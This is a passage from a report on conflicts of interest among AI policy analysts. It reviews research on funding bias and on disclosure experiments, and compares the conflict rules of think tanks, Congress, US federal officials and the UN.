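Non-financial interests may matter too. In one study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologists among their authors recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as those without. Radiologists may overrate the scans because they read them for a living, or they may know more about them. With only 12 guidelines, the difference could also be due to chance.

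There is less direct evidence on policy research. The most relevant study is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022). It used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences in reports from 26 university centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *How Funding Sources Impact University Energy Center Attitudes Towards Natural Gas*. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres that depended less on such funding wrote more favourably about renewable energy.

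Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, rejected this conclusion. They argued that the software could not measure attitudes to gas or renewables at all, and alleged other flaws. A program that scores tone could count "Replacing gas would bring huge health benefits" as praise for gas, because the sentence is positive and mentions gas. Bordoff is the founding director of the Columbia University energy centre that published the critique, so he has a professional stake in how people see such centres. Someone still has to answer the objection to the software on its merits, and until then the study is weak evidence.

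Other evidence is limited. Inside Climate News reported in *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* that a later review had found little research on the other ways fossil-fuel money might influence academics.

### How sincere people reach convenient conclusions

An experiment on lawsuits shows how money could distort a judgement without any dishonesty. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein published it with two colleagues in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the papers from a legal case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned one student to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student privately predicted what a real judge had awarded based on the same papers, and earned a bonus if the prediction was accurate. The pair then tried to agree on a settlement,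 and delay cost them both money.

Some pairs learned their roles before they read the papers and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about how much the judge would award, with the motorcyclists expecting a larger sum than the drivers. About 28% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% of the pairs who had read the papers first.

All the students had the same evidence and a reason to predict accurately, so those who knew their roles early must have read the papers differently. The roles were assigned at random, so existing sympathy for motorcyclists can't explain the difference. An analyst who already owns shares when she reads the evidence on liability law resembles the students who knew their roles before reading, while one who buys shares after making up her mind resembles the students who read first. This supports selling shares before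 the research starts, and suggests that selling just before publication would achieve much less.

The experiment was a short game in which students played for small sums and were told to take a side as part of their roles. A policy analyst has a reputation to protect and colleagues who will read her drafts. She also has years to get used to a convenient view and, if she owns shares in an AI company, far more money at stake.

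### What researchers have measured in AI

Two large studies of AI research counted company ties, but neither tested whether these ties changed anyone's policy advice. Hagendorff and Meding searched machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2019 and found that purely academic teams thanked a company in the acknowledgements of 15–20% of their papers. The share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year.

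In a limited comparison of the papers' contents, Hagendorff and Meding found that company researchers published on fashionable topics about two years before academics did, and that company papers did not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured it by searching for particular terms, and a paper can mention a social problem in order to play it down. Their method also missed the company ties of any researcher who had both a university post and a company job but listed only the university, as several of the seventeen academics who called for evidence-based AI policy did.

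Bosten and Kleinberg sorted language-processing papers by the affiliations their authors listed. Only 2.7% came entirely from company authors, so most of the ties they found were collaborations with universities. They took no position on whether this was harmful. A paper on translation software doesn't address who should pay when an AI system injures someone, so even a perfect count of its authors' employers wouldn't show whether company ties change experts' conclusions about policy. Abdalla and Abdalla's work on professors' funding, "The Grey Hoodie Project", has the same limit.

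### OpenAI employees' political donations

Political donations come closer to showing what AI company staff think about regulation. American law makes them public, along with the donor's employer. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, Pho and Waldron (2026) analysed federal records from January 2025 to June 2026 for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $50 million to two political networks, the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress who had championed a state AI safety law. The group denies that it opposes all regulation. It says it supports federal rules and objects to rules it thinks would stifle innovation, according to a report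 reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability (2026).

Several of Brockman's employees donated to the other side. Two gave a total of $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supported Bores, and a third gave $200,000 to another group backing him. Sixteen gave a total of $86,000 directly to his campaign. Seventeen gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047, a bill that OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed.

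So a job at an AI company, and presumably shares in it, did not stop these people from paying to elect candidates their president was trying to defeat or their company had opposed. Some later pressed Brockman directly. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that by the start of October he had told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) attributed the change to pressure from employees.

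The donations are weaker evidence about employees in general. The gifts listed above came from at most 36 people, at a company that already had 770 employees in 2023. Even if working at OpenAI had made most of its staff more hostile to regulation, a few dozen dissenters could still have given this money. The donors whose jobs Pho and Waldron describe were also mostly technical staff, not policy analysts. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told them that such employees have talents that are hard to replace and presumably feel secure in their jobs. A think-tank researcher who hopes an AI company will hire her next year is much less free to annoy it.

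At Anthropic, staff and leadership gave to the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the pro-regulation committee Public First, five of his employees gave it a total of $2.2 million, and 45 employees gave $254,000 directly to Bores. People who want strict AI rules may be more likely to apply to Anthropic, so these donations don't prove that the company shapes its employees' politics. Some OpenAI employees also supported the same candidates without any encouragement from Brockman, so views common among AI researchers may explain much of the giving at both companies.

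### Shaya Zarkesh's account of leaving Anthropic

Some people notice a change in their own judgement, though often only afterwards. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He quit in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he wrote that he had not fully appreciated "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he left.

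The pressure Zarkesh described came mainly from what he and his colleagues believed about themselves. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by arguing that its competitors can't be trusted to lead. That justification weakens if those competitors turn out to be more responsible than expected, so Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh wrote that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. He found the bias especially hard to recognise because the intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared it.

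This matters for policy because governments and companies are discussing how to slow the development of the most advanced models. Any agreement will suit some companies better than others and will face reasonable objections. Zarkesh worried that even Anthropic might struggle to tell its honest objections from its competitive ones. He expected every company's views on regulation to reflect its interests to some degree.

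His account fits the lawsuit experiment, and telling former colleagues that they may be fooling themselves takes some courage. But it is one man's memory, written after he changed his mind. He had also spent three months talking to people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, so he may have learned new facts as well as lost an old bias. Someone who left Anthropic and still agreed with it would be unlikely to write a letter like his.

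If he is right about the cause, selling shares would do little to help an analyst in his position, since leaving the job is what helped him.

### Separating selection from influence

If researchers found that analysts with company ties recommended lighter rules than analysts without them, this would not show that the ties had changed anyone's mind. The difference could be a selection effect, because people who already thought AI was fairly safe might be more willing to work for a developer, and the developer might prefer to hire them. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, which would produce a selection effect even if the job did not influence their views.

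Selling shares should help if owning them changes experts' judgement. But if companies pick experts who already agree with them, selling the shares won't help, and a think tank that wants balanced research will have to hire people with different views.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. For policy work, readers who don't know who wrote each paper would score how strict its recommendations are. The study would also need a comparison group, because events could change everyone's views at once. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that analysts who later take company jobs average 4 beforehand and 3 afterwards, while similar analysts who never take one go from 6 to 5.5 over the same years. The final gap is 2.5 points, but 2 of those points were there from the start. The tied group's average fell by 1 point and the other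 group's by 0.5, so at most half a point looks like company influence.

Even that half point is open to doubt, since an analyst may change her mind first and apply for the job as a result. To settle the question, a company with 200 suitable applicants for 100 paid policy fellowships could draw the names at random. The winners and losers would start with the same views on average, so any difference in what they recommended two years later would come from the fellowship. Such a lottery would be hard to arrange, perhaps because the company would have to give up choosing its own fellows.

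An easier test would ask analysts about rules that affect the same company in opposite ways. For example, chip export controls probably help Anthropic, while a ban on AI systems that build their successors would hurt it. An analyst who generally dislikes regulation would oppose both. If Anthropic shares were influencing her, she would tend to support the controls and oppose the ban. Some people hold both of those views for good reasons, so the test would need many analysts, preferably including some with shares in a company that the controls hurt, such as a chipmaker.

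### How far to discount a tied analyst

Readers have to decide now, without waiting for a lottery, how much weight to give an analyst with a company tie. A small calculation, in which all the rates are invented, shows what they would need to know.

A reader thinks a proposed testing rule is as likely to be harmful as to be good. An analyst without ties calls a rule harmful 70% of the time if it is harmful and 30% of the time if it is good. Out of 100 harmful rules and 100 good ones, she would call 70 of the harmful rules harmful, and 30 of the good ones. When she calls this rule harmful, the probability that it is harmful therefore rises from 50% to

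70 ÷ (70 + 30) = 70%.

Another analyst owns shares in a company that would have to pay for the testing. She calls a rule harmful 90% of the time if it is harmful and 60% of the time if it is good. Her verdict of "harmful" raises the probability only to

90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 60%.

But she would call only 10 of the 100 harmful rules good, and 40 of the 100 good ones. If she calls this rule good, the probability that it is good becomes

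40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%.

That is more than the 70% the reader would get if the analyst without ties gave the same verdict. This is the reasoning behind giving extra credit to people who argue against their own interests, as Holden Karnofsky did.

Expertise can offset the bias. If inside knowledge helped the shareholder recognise more of the good rules, so that she called 40% of them harmful instead of 60%, her verdict of "harmful" would raise the probability that a rule is harmful to 90 ÷ 130, or 69%. This is about the same as for the analyst without ties, and her verdict of "good" would be even stronger evidence than before. The two sides of the disclosure debate are in effect arguing about these rates. The medical studies suggest that ties shift the rates in the sponsor's favour, but they don't provide figures for AI policy.

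The calculation also depends on knowing which conclusion would benefit the analyst. People often disagree about this for AI companies, so two readers can see the same disclosure, do the arithmetic correctly and reach different answers. Suppose she owns Anthropic shares and calls the testing rule good. A reader who thinks the rule would cost Anthropic money will treat this as a statement against her interest and put the probability that the rule is good at 80%. A reader who thinks it would hurt Anthropic's rivals more will expect her to favour it. If her bias is equally strong in that direction, she calls 90% of good rules and 60% of harmful rules good, so this reader will put the probability at only 60%.

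A third reader might consider the two theories equally likely. Averaging the rates, he would expect her to call a rule good 65% of the time if it is good and 35% of the time if it is harmful. Her endorsement would therefore make him 65% confident that the rule is good, and her criticism would make him 65% confident that it is harmful. He would learn nothing extra from a statement against her interest, and would trust her slightly less than an analyst without ties, whatever she concluded.

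This disagreement came up in Bores's campaign. Committees that favour AI safety rules, including one Anthropic backed, spent $19 million supporting him, but he lost the June primary (Fortune, 2026). His opponent Jack Schlossberg had told voters that the race was a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", and Bores replied that it was "one ideology versus another" (Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic employee who gave him money was either supporting a law that would burden her own company or helping it against its competitors. Voters who knew where she worked would still have had to decide which.

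## Does disclosure help the reader?

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest, partly because it requires so little. The analyst keeps her shares and continues to write about the same subject, the think tank adds a sentence to the report, and the reader has to work out how much to discount the conclusions. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this, and in the best-known experiment, people who were truthfully warned of a conflict ended up worse off than people who were not warned.

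### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued that disclosure can backfire. Their evidence came from an experiment with 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, reported in full in Cain's dissertation of the same title. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion before guessing.

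Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group the advisers did too, so nobody had a conflict of interest. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value. One of these groups disclosed this incentive in a bold, underlined note directly below the advice, and the other kept it secret.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
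|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisers' earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the payment more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration and raised the estimators' average error by 30%. Estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both changes fell just short of statistical significance.

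With disclosure, the average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. An accurate average doesn't help a legislator who reads one report and makes one guess about how far to discount it.

Cain and his co-authors proposed that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence to exaggerate. Most people feel some guilt about misleading someone who trusts them, but less if that person has been warned. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both mechanisms and again concluded that disclosure can make advice more biased.

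The estimators discounted too little. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but the average gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50. One likely reason is anchoring, people's tendency to estimate close to a number they have just seen, even when they know they should ignore it. The note also didn't tell estimators how much the adviser had added, so even careful estimators had to guess how much to subtract.

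The experiment was flawed because students generally undervalued the coins, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so they could learn how far to trust the advice. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when they didn't disclose this and $255,000 when they had to. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more, and discounting tended to help them, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the earlier experiment.

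An analyst who cares about her reputation should be less likely to exaggerate. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make exaggeration worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### The pressure to follow disclosed advice

Disclosure can also make biased advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, had members of the public choose between two dice, each offering a different set of prizes. Choosers could see all the prizes, and in a pilot study 98% preferred die A. But some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took die B, and most of those advisers recommended die B.

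When these advisers kept their interest secret, 53% of the choosers who received this bad advice followed it. When advisers disclosed the interest in writing, 81% followed the advice, although they trusted it less. With more valuable prizes, disclosure raised the percentage who followed it from 36% to 82%.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on people to follow the advice. "I gain if you choose B" starts to sound like a request for a favour, which Sah and colleagues call the panhandler effect. They also describe insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a test on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get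 a bonus if they chose it, 42% did.

The dice experiments also tested ways to reduce the pressure. The share of choosers who followed bad advice fell from 84% to 52% when they learned of the conflict from the experimenters' written instructions instead of from the adviser. In another experiment, 92% followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 72% when they learned of it from the instructions and the adviser knew this, and 47% when the adviser didn't know. A chance to reconsider after the adviser had left reduced the share from 88% to 50%. Deciding in private did not remove the pressure by itself. Among people who met their adviser but then decided alone, 59% followed bad advice when the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 15% when the adviser had disclosed nothing.

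Someone who reads a think-tank report at her desk, and whose opinion of it the author will never learn, should feel little of this pressure. A legislator's assistant meeting the author in person is more exposed. Holden Karnofsky's habit of mentioning his marriage at the start of meetings was honest, but it resembles the kind of disclosure that produced the most pressure in these experiments. It would be better for the think tank to tell the assistant before the meeting, and for the assistant to decide what she thinks after the analyst has gone. (The dice prizes were worth $50 at most, and she may find it easier to disappoint an analyst when a national law is at stake.)

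These experiments give only weak support to moral licensing. In the first, 88% of advisers who disclosed their interest recommended the worse die, against 77% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But most advisers were already giving bad advice without disclosure, so the rate had little room to rise.

### Doctors who discounted sound research

Some readers trust research less when interests are disclosed. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the trials varied in rigour, and each summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health, or left the funder out. The doctors recognised the differences in rigour, but at any given level of rigour they found company-funded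 trials less credible and were less willing to act on them.

Supporters of disclosure hope readers will respond this way, but readers may also discount sound work. The doctors marked down even large, well-designed trials, and the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that this worried Kesselheim and his colleagues, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. If an analyst with company ties has written the only careful estimate of what a testing law would cost, a legislator who discounts it heavily may rely on a worse one.

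It is reasonable to trust a study somewhat less when its author has a conflict of interest, even if the study looks sound, because readers can't see withheld data or unpublished failures. The Incidental Economist makes this point but adds that nobody knows how much less to trust it.

The study's design may partly explain the doctors' scepticism. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Knowing this probably made them pay more attention to the funding line than they would at work.

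*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) avoided both problems. The researchers gave 354 French family doctors summaries of real company-funded trials without revealing the study's purpose. Each doctor read one summary, which had no disclosure, named the funder, or named the funder and gave the trial authors' company ties. The doctors then rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Compared with no disclosure, the average rating was 0.2 points higher when the summary named only the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also gave the authors' ties. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a modest one.

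*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding did not change how credible they found a study. Those who received company funding or visits from drug representatives themselves found the study more credible than their colleagues did. A reader's own ties may therefore matter as well as the author's.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the laboratory evidence and found conflicting results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers of a think-tank report seldom get such a clear signal.

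### How often researchers leave out their ties

Disclosure can't help readers who never see it. Critics found undisclosed company affiliations behind a call for evidence-based AI policy in 2025, but one article doesn't show how common the problem is. The best recent audit of technology research covers social media rather than AI policy. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the period covered by each journal's disclosure policy, had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their employees.

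They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% revealed any tie, even counting affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Disclosure showed no clear improvement over time. About a third of the papers handled by academic editors went to an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers mentioned that tie.

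These figures don't show that the authors were hiding anything. The most common tie was past collaboration, and someone who once wrote a paper with a Google employee may not think of that as a competing interest. But the audit probably missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The audit also couldn't detect shares, board seats or most consulting work, so it can't show how often researchers conceal equity, the tie that most worries critics of AI policy analysts.

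Medical researchers seem to do better at disclosure. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* identified 116 authors with relevant company payments across 21 articles on bowel disease. Of these authors, 77% had disclosed all their payments and 13% none. Medical journals have a standard disclosure form, and American law requires drug companies to report many payments to doctors, so outsiders can check what authors declare. But in a study Sah cites, only 8% of participants found their own doctor on a website listing such payments.

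Disclosure norms are weaker in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the leading conferences on language processing, doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although many journals require the same people to do so. They suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. This would remind people who forget to disclose, but it wouldn't expose an analyst who conceals shares in a private company, because there is usually no public list of its shareholders to check.

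### Three ways to disclose the same shares

Suppose a think-tank analyst recommends against a testing law and owns shares in a company that would have to pay for the tests. Her biography at the end of the report could mention that she used to work for the company and owns shares in it. The think tank could instead put a note beside the recommendation saying that she owns shares in a company the law would affect. A fuller note could add that the shares are worth $3 million, twenty times her salary, and that the law would probably reduce their value.

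The biography is the weakest of these, because readers may take a tie such as "formerly of OpenAI" as a qualification. In an experiment Sah describes, about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon explain treatments for prostate cancer. When he admitted that surgeons are biased towards surgery, the share of men choosing surgery rose from 65% to 74%, and they trusted his expertise more. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found a similar effect with a blogger, but it weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

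A note beside the recommendation should make readers think about the tie as they weigh the advice, but this is an inference because none of these experiments compared the same disclosure in a biography and beside a recommendation. Position alone is also unlikely to be enough. Estimators in the coin-jar experiment saw the note directly below the advice and learned from it which way the adviser's interest pointed, yet they still did worse.

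Cain and a colleague tested more directly whether it helps to tell people the direction of a possible bias. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, first showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the person who suggested the figure wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read only that this person might want to push their answer up or down. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and neither warning made a measurable difference. This small study gives reason to doubt that stating the direction helps much, though the students had no policy argument to examine.

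There is even less evidence on disclosing the size of the stake. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people worried about seeming to distrust an adviser whether the disclosed conflict was big or small, but that doesn't show whether knowing the size helps them correct for the conflict. In the French trial, disclosing the authors' ties as well as the funder's name lowered doctors' confidence by 0.6 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 0.2. The fuller disclosure listed which authors had ties, but not how much money they had received.

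The case for the fullest note therefore rests less on experiments than on reasoning. To correct for a bias, a reader needs to know its size and direction. Since people may dispute the direction, a colleague without shares should write that part of the note, and should say so if the effect on the company is unclear.

A better experiment would give legislators' assistants the same report with one of the three disclosures, or with none. Half the copies would contain a serious error that favoured the author's company. The most useful disclosure would lower the assistants' confidence in the flawed copies more than in the sound ones.

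## The rules that think tanks, governments and the United Nations apply

An analyst's employer largely determines whether she has to declare her shares, sell them or avoid working on a subject. An American official who helps write AI rules and owns shares in an AI developer can go to prison, while a think-tank analyst who proposes the same rules with the same shares answers only to her employer, whose policy may not be public.

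Five sets of rules are public and specific enough to compare. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) and RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) are think tank policies, though RAND's covers only research that the US Public Health Service funds. The others are the US House of Representatives' rule for witnesses, the federal law for executive-branch officials, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI.

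| | Brookings | RAND (health research) | House witnesses | US officials | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Staff, affiliates, contractors, outside authors | Everyone who designs, conducts or reports the research | Witnesses from outside government | Senior officials publicly, many others confidentially | Candidates and members |
| Company jobs | Yes | Pay from the past 12 months | On the CV | Yes | In general terms |
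| Shares | Above 5% of the company | Above $5,000 | No | Yes | In general terms |
| Board seats | Yes, even unpaid | In health-related organisations | Yes | Yes | In general terms |
| Spouse's interests | Yes, if known | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Who receives the declaration | Vice-president and general counsel | Administrators and general counsel's office | The committee, which publishes it | Agency ethics office | The UN, with the nomination |
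| Who decides on recusal | Vice-president and general counsel | General counsel's office | Nobody | The law requires it unless the agency grants a waiver | Not stated |
| Penalty for a breach | Up to dismissal | Up to dismissal | Possible prosecution for a false statement | Prison or a civil penalty | Not stated |

### Think tanks and AI research groups

Brookings staff and resident affiliates need written approval from a vice-president and the general counsel before they join any board, and those two officials can attach conditions. A scholar whose outside post bears on her work has thirty days to list it on her Brookings web page, where it should normally stay until a year after the post ends. She must also disclose it in any Brookings publication to which it directly relates. The chair of the board decides whether the president of Brookings may take an outside post. Who approves a leader's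 outside posts is an important question for any think tank whose leader joins Anthropic's trust, and neither Carnegie nor the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) appears to have published a rule on it.

The policy is much weaker on shares. Ownership counts as a "Material Interest" only above 5% of a company. Anthropic was worth roughly $1 trillion in late November 2026, so a Brookings scholar could own almost $50 billion of it without having a "Material Interest". Yet she may not accept more than $150 in gifts from an organisation she deals with in her work. A 5% threshold makes some sense for a scholar whose family firm wants to sell Brookings office furniture, but not for shares in a very large AI company.

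Smaller holdings can still fall under the policy, because Brookings also requires its people to report anything that improperly influences their work or appears to. $3 million in Anthropic shares could easily qualify. But the shareholder has to recognise that her shares might be influencing her, and people are bad at noticing this in themselves.

Brookings (2025) requires outside authors to fill in a disclosure form with every submission, however short, and tells them to "err on the side of disclosure" if they are unsure. A form like this might have prompted the seventeen academics who called for evidence-based AI policy in 2024 to mention their companies. But the form goes to Brookings, which then decides whether to pass the information on to readers.

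RAND's health rules are stricter about shares. A researcher must report if she, her spouse, a dependent child or anyone else in her household owns more than $5,000 of equity in a company related to her work. Administrators check the declarations against the companies that the research could affect, before RAND submits a proposal and every quarter after the project starts. If the general counsel's office finds a conflict, it can approve measures such as a notice in publications, an independent monitor, the researcher's removal from part of the project, or the sale of her shares.

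When a senior researcher has a conflict, RAND must also tell the public which company is involved and roughly how much the interest is worth, either online or within five business days of a request. RAND can give the value as a range, which is $50,000 wide for interests above $100,000. A reader could learn that a lead researcher held between $3,000,000 and $3,050,000 in one company, which is far more detail than think-tank biographies usually give. For shares without a market price, RAND may instead state that it can't readily determine the value.

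If a researcher declares an interest late, RAND has 120 days to check whether the work she did in the meantime was biased. If it was, RAND must tell the agency that paid for it. Brookings' policy has no comparable rule.

RAND has these rules because federal regulations require them at any institution that takes Public Health Service money. They would not normally cover a RAND paper on licensing AI developers. Staff must also follow a general conflict-of-interest policy, which requires them to report more interests than the health rules do, but its text does not appear to be public. RAND's *Research Integrity* page mentions staff training, project screening and "a policy of mandatory disclosure", but gives no thresholds or penalties.

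The other institutions disclose less. The Carnegie Endowment's published funding policy covers its donors, not what its scholars own. CNAS and CSET do not appear to have published policies on their analysts' shares. Georgetown, which houses CSET, must publish rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, but those rules would not cover a CSET paper about OpenAI. Among AI research groups, METR says publicly that it refuses money from AI companies, but neither METR nor Epoch AI appears to have published a rule on equity that staff already own.

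Think tanks can easily publish a conflict-of-interest policy. The *Conflicts of Interest Policy* of RUSI, a British defence think tank, requires employees to disclose actual or potential conflicts as soon as they identify them. The Quincy Institute's *Transparency and Conflict of Interest* page covers both its donors and its staff.

Outsiders can't complain that a think tank has broken a conflict-of-interest policy they haven't seen, however strict it may be. Carnegie disclosed Holden Karnofsky's marriage on his web page, but readers couldn't tell whether he was following a rule, negotiating an exception or volunteering the information.

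### Witnesses before the House

House Rule XI requires witnesses from outside government to submit a written statement and a CV. They must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and date from roughly the previous three years. They must also state whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The rule counts directors, officers and advisers as fiduciaries and makes no exception for unpaid ones. Committees normally put the statements online by the day after the hearing. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees.

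The US House asks witnesses about board seats but not about equity. An Anthropic trustee would have to declare the role, but a witness with $3 million in Anthropic shares could argue against a testing law without disclosing them. A witness's CV should show a current company job, though it might leave out a small consultancy.

Adding a question to the form about shares that the witness or her spouse owns in affected companies would close most of this gap. It might also work better than a note in a think-tank report. A legislator who sees the answer can ask the witness about it in public, including whether she thinks the law would raise or lower the share price, which someone reading a report would have to guess.

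### The criminal law for officials

Section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208) requires recusal, not just disclosure. An executive-branch official may not participate personally and substantially in a matter if she knows it affects her own financial interests, or those of her spouse or minor child. The same applies to the financial interests of any organisation she serves as a director, trustee, officer or employee, or with which she is negotiating for a job. The Brookings and RAND policies don't specifically mention job negotiations.

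The law applies to "particular matters". These include a contract or investigation involving a named company, and rules aimed at an identifiable group, such as the developers of the largest AI models. They don't include policies that affect a large and varied group of people, such as a change in income tax.

This explains much of Paul Christiano's recusal at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a financial interest in OpenAI. Section 208 would therefore bar a government employee in his position from evaluating OpenAI's models without a waiver, even if he owned no shares himself.

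An exemption lets officials keep small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limit is $15,000 for a matter involving particular companies. For a rule that covers a whole industry, it is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. At $88.30, the price at the end of Anthropic's first week of trading, an official could own 169 Anthropic shares and still help investigate the company, or 283 and still work on a licensing rule. OpenAI remains private, so the exemption doesn't cover its shares. Diversified mutual funds are also exempt, so an official can keep an ordinary pension.

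An agency can also waive the ban if it decides that an interest is not substantial enough to affect the official's work, so in practice the law's strictness depends on who signs the waivers. David Sacks kept hundreds of technology investments with the help of waivers.

Section 208 does not treat a past job as a financial interest once the official no longer holds shares in the company. Under a separate ethics regulation, however, officials should generally stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party for a year after joining the government, unless their agency authorises them to take part. That regulation would still have applied to Collin Burns, who had reportedly sold his Anthropic shares.

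An official who breaks section 208 faces up to a year in prison, or five years if the breach was wilful. The Justice Department can also seek a civil penalty. Prosecutors bring few of these cases, and an administration that has granted a generous waiver is unlikely to prosecute the official who relied on it.

### Experts on loan from think tanks

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years at first and four in total. Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown to the White House this way. An expert on loan counts as the agency's employee under section 208, so he can't work on AI rules while owning a large block of AI shares unless he gets a waiver. He also remains an employee of his university or think tank, and its financial interests count as his own. A researcher on loan from RAND, for example, couldn't help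 an agency decide whether to give RAND a contract.

The law doesn't cover the financial interests of the people who fund his employer. If a donor to a research centre owns Anthropic shares, chip export controls may make the donor richer without changing the centre's own finances in any direct, predictable way. Section 208 would then let the centre's expert work on the controls. Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about borrowed experts was largely about this gap. It would be hard to close because an agency would have to find out what every donor owned, and very rich donors have small stakes in a very wide range of investments.

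### The tax on selling

Selling an asset to avoid a conflict of interest is cheaper for US officials than for think-tank analysts. Under section 1043 of the US tax code, an official who has to sell for this reason can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. If she gets the certificate before the sale and puts the money into US government securities or an approved diversified fund within 60 days, she pays no federal tax on the gain until she sells the new investment. The same rule applies to her spouse.

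Suppose an official and an analyst each own $2 million of shares that cost them almost nothing. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 20%, and people with high incomes pay a further 3.8% on investment income. Without a deferral, each would owe about

$2,000,000 × 0.238 = $476,000,
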